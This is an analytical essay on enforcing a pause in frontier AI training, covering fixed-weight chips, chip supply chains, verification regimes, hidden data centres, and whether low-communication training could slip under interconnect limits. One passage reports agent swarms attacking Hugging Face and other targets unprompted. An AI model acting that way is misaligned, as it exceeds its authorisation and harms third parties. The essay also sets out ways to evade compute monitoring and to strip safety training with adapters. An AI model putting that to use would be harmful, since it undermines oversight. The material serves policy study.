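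A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected to phone and laptop chips that cannot train AI, because the restriction would control what people do with their own machines. The hardwired pause has less need for such chips. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that a person training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and they direct their controls at much larger fleets.

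### One model in silicon

The most restrictive design fixes a model's weights permanently in the chip. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has built such a chip, the HC1. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. TSMC makes the 815-square-millimetre chip with a 6-nanometre process.

An ordinary accelerator stores a model's weights in memory and fetches them from there. The HC1 stores them in mask ROM, whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, a single transistor can both store four bits of a weight and perform the multiplication that uses them. Because the chip doesn't fetch weights from external memory, it needs no HBM. It also needs no liquid cooling or advanced packaging, and ten cards fit in an air-cooled server that draws 2,500 watts.

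Taalas claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200 and eight or nine times as many as a Cerebras chip running the same model. Nobody had published independent tests when AI Central described the chip. The HC1 cannot pretrain a new model to replace the one it holds, because its weights cannot change.

The same property makes the design expensive to use. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade-press article, notes that nobody can repair or replace the model without making a new chip, and concludes that the approach does not suit cloud services or fast-changing applications. A larger model would also need many chips joined by fast links. At the HC1's density, DeepSeek-R1 would fill 84 chips. Better manufacturing could reduce the number, but a fixed-weight version of a frontier model would still be a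 much larger engineering project than the HC1.

Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would make fixed-weight chips more attractive, since at present a new model may make such a chip obsolete soon after it is finished. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) suggests that these chips could become a new kind of consumer hardware even without a treaty, once training stabilises. This is a forecast, but it supports the economic logic of the plan, because a treaty that stopped new frontier models would create the stability such chips need.

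The HC1 is not completely fixed, however. Alongside the mask ROM, it has SRAM for the KV cache and for LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust a model's behaviour. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. An operator could train the adapter on conventional chips and load it into the HC1. ETN says that the chip's model cannot be fine-tuned, which conflicts with this account unless ETN means only the permanent weights.

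Adapters would do little to help someone pretrain a new frontier model on fixed-weight chips, because the weights would stay the same. But they would weaken any assurance that the chips produce only approved behaviour. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues that an attacker who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning at negligible cost, and that there is no known way to prevent this. An adapter could also remove the safety training from a model whose permanent weights a treaty body had approved. A small group of conventional chips, of the kind the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could be enough to train the adapter.

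Drafters could prohibit adapter memory, but then operators could not correct a fault in the model or adapt it to a specialised task. They could instead require the chip to accept only signed adapters, but that would bring back the lock that fixed weights were supposed to make unnecessary. A middle course may be reasonable, since a treaty aimed at new frontier models could tolerate small changes to old ones.

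### Why the pause might last ten years

Part of the case for a long pause is that few companies can make advanced chips, and the MIRI draft relies on the same fact. Eichengreen and colleagues add that ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that authorities can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one. *Building the pause button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says that ASML's machines have remote kill switches.

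A halt to AI chips need not stop the rest of the electronics industry. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, which also makes processors for phones and computers. Controls on packaging and HBM would therefore mostly affect AI chips. They would not restrict chips like the HC1, which use neither, but they would also fail to cover SRAM chips that can train models. The 12 percent figure will probably rise as AI chips move to newer processes.

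Supply-chain control is more useful against new chips than against existing ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that power over a bottleneck depends on market share, inventories and how long a rival would take to build new capacity. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He thinks either power would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain in secret. But if one of them openly refused to pause, he expects the others could only slow it down.

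Eichengreen and colleagues also argue that a violation would have to be very large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. Going significantly beyond Astra, Eichengreen and colleagues write, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to convince the world that it was using them to serve customers. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese run on that scale would use a large part of the country's capacity.

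A smaller fleet could do the same work more slowly. By Fithian's figures, 10,000 hidden chips would match the Astra run in 40 to 60 months, and about 3,300 to 5,000 would match it in ten years. Either fleet would only reproduce a model that already existed, but the estimate shows why the authors warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

Better algorithms would further reduce the number of chips a training run needs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI uses, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers could run fewer large experiments, and Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on the rate of progress. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that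 any policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer detect training runs. The ten-year estimate implies that training runs would not shrink to that size sooner.

Finally, Eichengreen and colleagues argue that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which a state that cheats today faces the other's response later. In the textbook version, the cheater makes a one-off gain g, but the agreement collapses and the cheater loses c every year afterward. If the state values each year at a fraction d of the year before, those future losses are worth c × d/(1 − d) today, and it cheats only if g is larger. A patient state with d = 0.9 would cheat only for a gain of more than nine times the annual loss, while a state with d = 0.5 would cheat for any gain larger than one year's loss. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that American and Chinese policymakers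 may lack the necessary patience.

The calculation also assumes that the game continues after someone cheats. If a secret training run gave one country a decisive advantage, the other might have no chance to retaliate. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that, between equally capable countries, an agreement holds only if a cheater would need a long enough lead to win decisively. Retiring training-capable chips helps because a cheater would then take longer to build such a lead.

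### Objections

The following critics wrote about pausing AI in general, but their objections also apply to the hardwired pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

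The hardwired pause addresses the worry about authoritarian states by requiring China to stop as well. It preserves the benefits of existing models but gives up those of models that would otherwise be trained. The disagreement about safety is harder to settle. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks the work will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause at once and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

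An article from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic's discussion of pausing AI development for not specifying what would end a pause. The article argues that without conditions for resuming, a pause only defers the problem. A ten-year limit partly answers this, because it gives developers and governments a date to plan for. But safety research could take more or less than ten years, and governments would need some way to tell when AI is safe to develop.

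The same article quotes Anthropic's judgement that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". That is plausible for small runs, but Fithian replies that only very large ones could advance the frontier. The objection therefore becomes stronger as algorithms improve and smaller runs can achieve more. It is also stronger for anyone who shares MIRI's fear that a run much smaller than today's largest could be dangerous, because the hardwired pause would allow training at a scale that the MIRI draft would ban.

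Some supporters of a halt would consider the plan too lenient. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes eliminating AI chips and the factories that build them, an option MIRI's drafters rejected. The hardwired pause would keep advanced factories running, so a state that left the agreement could use them to make training-capable chips again. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor chip fabrication strictly.

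The pause could also protect the leading companies. If nobody could train a competing frontier model, and chips ran only models on an approved list, the developers of those models could charge more and improve their services less. Eichengreen and colleagues say these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Approving many models would reduce this risk, particularly open-weight models that any operator can serve, though these are also the easiest for an attacker to modify.

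Inference-only chips might speed up some kinds of progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it reasoned at greater length or made many attempts at each problem. Chips designed for cheap, fast inference would make that easier, so a plan that encourages states to build them would have to consider how much they could improve the performance of existing models.

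Existing models would also remain available for harmful uses. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a pause fails because nobody can verify frontier capability and because knowledge cannot be withdrawn once it spreads. The hardwired pause avoids the first problem by verifying chips instead of capability. It does less to prevent misuse of existing models, so the article recommends that governments focus on controlling AI's most dangerous uses rather than on stopping AI.

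## The case for relying on other measures

Some people who want rules on AI would not base them on hardware limits. Several verification researchers treat such a limit as one check among many, and some omit it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose ways to manage the riskiest AI research while companies keep building data centres and selling AI services. Amodei takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

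### Several kinds of check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. One works on the chip itself, some use equipment outside the chip, and the rest depend on people. Secure hardware on the chip could sign a certificate recording what work the chip had done. Taps on network cables could show what data passes between machines, and sensors could estimate the amount of computing from physical signals such as power draw. Whistleblower programmes would rely on what employees know. A state that learned to forge the certificates would still have to deceive the sensors and prevent its engineers from reporting it.

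The paper covers rules on models, data and code as well as computing capacity, so its methods could check more than the size of a training run. A treaty might ban training on certain dangerous biological data. A cluster cap would not enforce such a ban, but an inspector who could validate a developer's data and code might.

Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* in the same year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the two reports and found that both include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, surprise inspections, devices on and off the chip, and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Both also include tracking chip production and keeping a register of where the chips are.

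The two reports differ on hardware limits. Harack and colleagues include restrictions on bandwidth or latency, advance approval of training runs, and firmware licences without which a chip stops working. Baker and colleagues include none of these and would instead have inspectors rerun part of the work that an operator declares. Neither report includes caps on chip production or limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision, both of which the MIRI draft allows.

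Much of this equipment does not yet exist in usable form. The Institute for Progress says that most of the promising technologies have not reached a working prototype, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Measures that depend on people could start sooner because they need no new devices, but they require access that a rival state may refuse.

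To speed up the work, the institute proposes a government and industry consortium that would persuade AI companies and large cloud providers to contribute hardware for researchers to test and break. One rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams receive small clusters, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The institute gives no date for a finished system. Scher and colleagues' estimate of two to five years covers only mechanisms that could withstand a determined state, but it is a reasonable guide to the hardest part.

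### The chips that nobody has declared

Every method so far applies to chips whose location inspectors know. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into three problems and ask at what size of violation each becomes unmanageable:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime.** Chips in monitored facilities must not be used to break the agreement. If monitoring leaves doubt, inspectors can cut the power to the whole building.
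- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go to monitored facilities. If tracking fails, the coalition can halt production, because only a handful of firms make the chips and their key components.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find chips that already exist and that their owners have not declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect today's methods to solve the problems of escape and acquisition, if only by shutting down facilities or factories, and to keep working even if less computing power comes to count as dangerous. Shutdown cannot make up for failed detection, because a government cannot shut down a facility it has not found. They conclude that detection would fail first as thresholds fall.

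Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. A 1 MW facility can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100 kW facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

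The table also shows how long a hidden facility of each size would take to complete each of two training runs, assuming each H100 works at half its 16-bit speed. The smaller run is at the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, and the larger is about the size of the largest runs of 2025.

| Hidden facility | Power | Outward signs | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 4 months |
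| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital | 23 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 320 years |

How much the weakness matters therefore depends on the threshold. A government trying to prevent runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can tolerate an undiscovered facility of 1,000 chips. The same facility could break the MIRI ban in a little over three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. As algorithms improved, the larger run would need fewer FLOP and move towards the left of the table.

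Other evidence about what states can find is mixed. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This share understates what a government could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, even when it had not located the chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner.

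Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of those as well, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is high, at up to ten times the number of chips Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train Astra. The largest hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, since the untraced chips would belong to many owners.

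Power records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres. A steady load of 10 MW stands out from most commercial buildings, which use less electricity at night, but it resembles the load of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. An owner could also disguise a data centre's heat or power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with such concealment, nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

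The 10 MW figure rests on one analysis, by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. More importantly, detection gets easier with time if the coalition tracks new chips successfully, because governments would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement, and those would become less useful as they aged.

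None of this favours monitoring over hardware limits, because neither works on a hidden chip. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves accept strict hardware measures. They adopt the MIRI draft's rules on monitored facilities, unverifiable chips and untracked factories, but don't say where the threshold should be.

### Slow links compared with rerun work

At declared sites, the main alternative to slowing the links is to record what passes over them and rerun some of the work. In outline, it could work like this:

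1. The operator declares each job, including the model, the code and the inputs, and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. Any later change to the files would change the fingerprint.
2. Taps on the cables record the data that enters and leaves each pod, or a fingerprint of it.
3. Inspectors choose pieces of the recorded work at random, rerun them on machines they trust, and compare the results with the record.

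Inspectors can probably catch a banned run by rerunning a small random sample of a data centre's work. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly completes one banned run of 10^24 FLOP during a month of legal serving. At half speed the cluster performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so the hidden run is 0.8 percent of its work. If inspectors rerun 300 random pieces of equal size, the chance that at least one comes from the hidden run is 1 − 0.992^300, or about 90 percent. Rerunning such a piece would expose the run, because the operator could not have declared the piece truthfully.

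The calculation assumes that the record is complete. An operator could try to train in the gaps between declared jobs and keep the traffic away from the taps, which is one reason to measure power as well. Reruns must also match the original closely enough for a mismatch to be evidence of a false declaration. Accelerators often round slightly differently from one run to the next, and Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to making a model's inference exactly repeatable.

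An inspector learns much less from an interconnect limit. It shows that pods cannot exchange gradients quickly, but not which model they hold, whether someone is fine-tuning it within a pod, or whether its users are doing prohibited research.

| | Interconnect limit | Recording and rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors learn | how fast pods can exchange data | which model ran, and on what, in the sampled work |
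| Rules it can support | no ordinary large training run across pods | limits on training, data, and which models may run |
| When it acts | beforehand, by making the run very slow | afterwards, by exposing a false declaration |
| Secrets at risk | the layout of the site and its traffic volumes | model weights, code and users' prompts |
| Burden on lawful work | slower loading of models and some serving | computing for the reruns, but full-speed links |

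The main drawback of rerunning work is that it puts secrets at risk. The trusted machine needs the model's weights and the user's prompt, which AI companies and their customers most want to protect. Baker and colleagues treat storing such data as a separate problem. The Institute for Progress hopes that automated spot checks could compare results without showing inspectors the data. It also suggests that a trusted AI system could examine the sensitive files, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both parties would first have to trust that system, which is hard when either might have tampered with it. An interconnect limit avoids this problem because an inspector can check it by following cables.

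The methods also work well together. At the 1.4 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate for serving, a pod sends about 120 GB a day, which fits on a laptop's drive. During training it would send about 134 GB per second, or more than 11 million GB a day. Slow links would let inspectors keep a full record with little storage. With fast links, they would probably store only fingerprints and depend on the operator to keep the data. Scher and Thiergart list both methods, which suggests that verification researchers disagree more about emphasis than about principle.

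### Slowing automated research

Fist, Khan and Amodei worry most about AI systems that do AI research, because each generation could help build the next with less human oversight. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" this work through international coordination. Fist and colleagues responded in August that the request could mean almost anything. They found good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but much weaker evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

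They therefore propose a rule that would apply only if the danger appeared. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing capacity and staff from that research to running existing models and building applications, or to work that would make further automation safer, such as better monitoring of models and stronger cyber defences.

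The thresholds do not exist yet. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, to write guidelines on the thresholds and on the human oversight that automated research needs. It does not recommend that companies or governments commit to the guidelines, and a breach would trigger only "consideration" of a reallocation. This keeps the burden low if the danger never appears, but it also gives other governments nothing to inspect or rely on.

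The institute also wants to extend America's lead over China, to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage the risks. It says Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and estimates that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. If the United States slowed its own research by more than eight months while China kept its pace, it would lose its lead. The institute would widen the gap through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft of model weights, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. Whether a country facing such controls would also sign an agreement is a matter of bargaining, not verification.

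Amodei gave two reasons for writing his September essay. He argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. Because the attack involved running a model rather than training one, limits on training hardware would not have stopped the agents once the model existed.

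He proposes that companies first give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, to check safety practices during training as well as test the finished model. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allowed. He says that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

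Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asked for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models for the first 14 days after its training. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

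The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that six generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, close to the time Amodei says would be valuable. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

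Inspecting the cables or the power supply can't show whether a company is observing a waiting period, since the same chips run the same model whether it answers customers or designs experiments, so someone inside the company has to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that evaluators have so far received less access than promised because companies want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to open their systems to American evaluators, Chinese and American companies will probably hesitate more to open theirs to each other's governments. Amodei's plan is therefore most convincing as domestic regulation.

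### Why they would leave inference alone

The Institute for Progress argues that any policy must slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. This is partly because wider use of AI could raise growth and help find cures for diseases, benefits that would be lost if a government restricted AI services to prevent a danger that might not materialise.

Making companies shift chips from research to serving could also improve safety. A company that keeps its best models for internal research could gain a growing advantage over everyone else, for example in cyber operations. Shifting chips to serving would give more people access to its models. Defenders also need inference, and the institute would give operators of critical infrastructure free computing capacity to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them.

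The institute also fears that if the public saw serious harm and the government had no targeted response ready, lawmakers might turn to crude measures such as the proposed ban on new AI data centres. It warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

A weakness of this position is that automated research is itself largely inference. A model reads code, proposes an experiment and writes the program to test it. A company that moved chips from training to inference could use them to run thousands of such researchers. The institute's rule can account for this because it applies to activities instead of hardware, but someone must then determine what each chip is doing. An interconnect limit does not reveal this, though rerunning work might, with the loss of secrecy described above.

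### The hardware limits they would accept

Neither plan would cap the clusters of American companies or slow the links between them. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make it easier to build and power data centres. It would accept both devices that meter a data centre's activity and verification features inside chips, if they keep companies' data private. It also wants the government to track where American chips are sold.

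Both plans rely on hardware limits for China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In the November essay he endorses three American bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 similarly argues for tighter controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

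A treaty that capped cluster size or limited interconnects would bind every party, while export controls bind only the buyer, and the seller can tighten or drop them without asking anyone.

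## Whether a frontier training run could fit under the limits

Cluster caps and interconnect limits, whether set by a treaty or an exporter, rest on the assumption that a large training run needs many chips joined by fast links. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, weakens that assumption. A state could try it inside a declared data centre with slow links between pods, or across many small undeclared sites connected over the internet.

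### Local steps and rare exchanges

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. One round works like this:

1. Every group of chips starts from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each group trains by itself for H steps on its own share of the text. The groups exchange nothing, and their copies of the model gradually drift apart.
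3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ, is the accumulated change from all H steps.
4. The groups average their differences and apply the average to the old parameters: θ_new = θ_old − α × (average Δ). All the copies are then identical again, and the next round begins.

If α is 1, the fourth step just averages the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one and produces a much better model than plain averaging.

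Like a gradient, Δ has one number for each parameter, so its size does not depend on how many steps it covers. Exchanging it every 500 steps instead of every step therefore cuts total traffic 500-fold, but the drift between copies causes some loss of quality. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes two copies descending parallel valleys with a hill between them. Each has improved, but their average may sit on the hill and perform worse than either copy.

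Later versions keep the same basic idea. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues, so the links never have to carry the whole update at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the groups also stop waiting for each other. A central program combines whichever updates have arrived and sends back the result.

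Douillard and colleagues, who work at Google, developed this version to cope with chip failures. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole cluster. They simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, and found that an ordinary run that adjusts to failures would do useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a run split into eight decoupled groups. Companies therefore have a reason to improve low-communication training even if they don't intend to evade a treaty. The MIRI draft's ban on research into training across scattered sites would also stop work that makes ordinary data centres more reliable.

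### What the method has achieved

The best-controlled results come from small models. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight groups, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and matched ordinary training at every size they tried. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on tests with images, against 70.1 and 58.7 for the same model trained in the ordinary way. Differences this small could easily be noise.

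The largest published training runs across multiple sites have used the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed runs, which a developer spreads across several clusters, from decentralised runs, which use hardware contributed by a community. A state breaking a treaty would presumably use a distributed run, but most of the sizeable published runs are decentralised. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest decentralised run. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run, but each update used contributions from at most 20 sites, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

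| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | no figure | 94.5% | no figure |
| MMLU score | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag score | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |

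Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B with roughly half the training text, but this does not establish how much the method reduces quality at that size. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues used different data and a different training recipe, to which they attribute most of the remaining gaps. A clean test would train the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in a single data centre. They made that kind of comparison only on small models.

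Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's run, and about a thousandth of the largest runs of 2025. It is also about eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, from late 2024. If such runs kept growing eightfold every 15 months, they would match the largest runs of 2025 in about four years. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and their size depends on how many chips volunteers offer as well as on the training method.

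No published run has tested training on sites as small as those the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Each Covenant site had eight B200s, which have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s by Rahman's figures for Nvidia's racks of the same generation, so each would have had to register.

### The July 2026 experiment

Interconnect limits face a different test because inspectors know where the chips are and control the links between them. In their experiment comparing training and serving traffic on two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to train under such a limit. The servers held four A100 chips in all and were joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server recorded how much data crossed the link, and a separate machine raised an alert when the traffic passed a threshold.

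They ran three kinds of work:

- **Ordinary training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, one that divides its parameters into experts as DeepSeek's models do. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second.
- **Serving.** They generated text with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with a model called Wan2.2. Text produced around 10 KB per second on average. Images, requested once every two seconds, produced bursts of up to 700 KB per second. Videos take so much computing that they left long gaps between bursts.
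- **DiLoCo.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B again, but let each server work alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Most of the time the link was silent, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second.

The monitor still detected the DiLoCo run, because the run's traffic spikes were more than a hundred times the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set a second alert for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, which averages 0.56 MB per second and is therefore stricter for sustained traffic. An hour of image generation at its peak rate would move 2.5 GB and set off this alert, so a busy image service might need a higher threshold.

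An alert only helps if someone responds to it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that inspectors could instead enforce a hard limit of 1 MB per second, which would make training too slow to finish in a reasonable time. They also tested whether the limit interferes with lawful work, and the only clear conflict was again with loading models. They suggest allowing infrequent bursts or loading models through a server that the inspectors trust.

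The researchers describe the work as a starting point and list its limitations. They used four older chips, with links inside each server about 20 times slower than in a production machine, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier cluster. The models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, and the serving tests left out common techniques such as KV caching. They did not test the research experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing, or scientific uses such as weather simulation. The monitor sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and watched only the main channels. It also ran on the operator's own machines, which they say makes it "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need equipment that the operator could not alter, and nobody has yet tested such equipment against a determined attack.

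Their ordinary training run also exaggerates the contrast because it split each copy of the model between the two servers, which then had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. In practice, developers keep that traffic inside a pod where they can.

The most important limitation is that Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether someone could carry out a dangerous training run with much less traffic than their DiLoCo run, which they call a naive attempt.

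### The margin at one megabyte per second

A frontier model has a much larger update to exchange than Llama 3.1 8B. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the update is 1.342 TB, the same size as one step's gradients. Sending it at 1 MB per second takes 1,342,000 seconds, or about 15.5 days. If the chips exchange updates every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, the exchanges should be 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, apart. The update would have to be about 270 times smaller to avoid holding up the chips. Without any reduction, a run that would take three months on full-speed links would take about 67 years.

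Published compression methods already provide part of that factor. In the Covenant run, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It added the rest to its next update, so they were delayed rather than lost. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, which gives the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The calculation above assumes 16 bits per number, which makes the compression about 73-fold.

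The reduction in data received is smaller. In the Covenant run, every site downloaded the compressed updates of all the others, up to 19. The table shows how many times longer an exchange would take than the computing between exchanges, for a 671-billion-parameter model at 1 MB per second in each direction. The third column assumes each pod sends and receives just one compressed update, which no published run of this kind has achieved. The last column assumes each pod receives 19, as in the Covenant run.

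| Steps between exchanges | No compression | 73-fold compression, one update received | 73-fold compression, 19 updates received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (as in Covenant-72B) | 4,500 times | 61 times | 1,200 times |
| 100 (as in INTELLECT-1) | 1,300 times | 18 times | 350 times |
| 500 (as in the July experiment) | 270 times | 3.7 times | 70 times |

On these assumptions, published methods reduce the 270-fold margin to somewhere between 4-fold and 70-fold. A three-month run would then take between about 11 months, which a patient government might accept, and more than 17 years.

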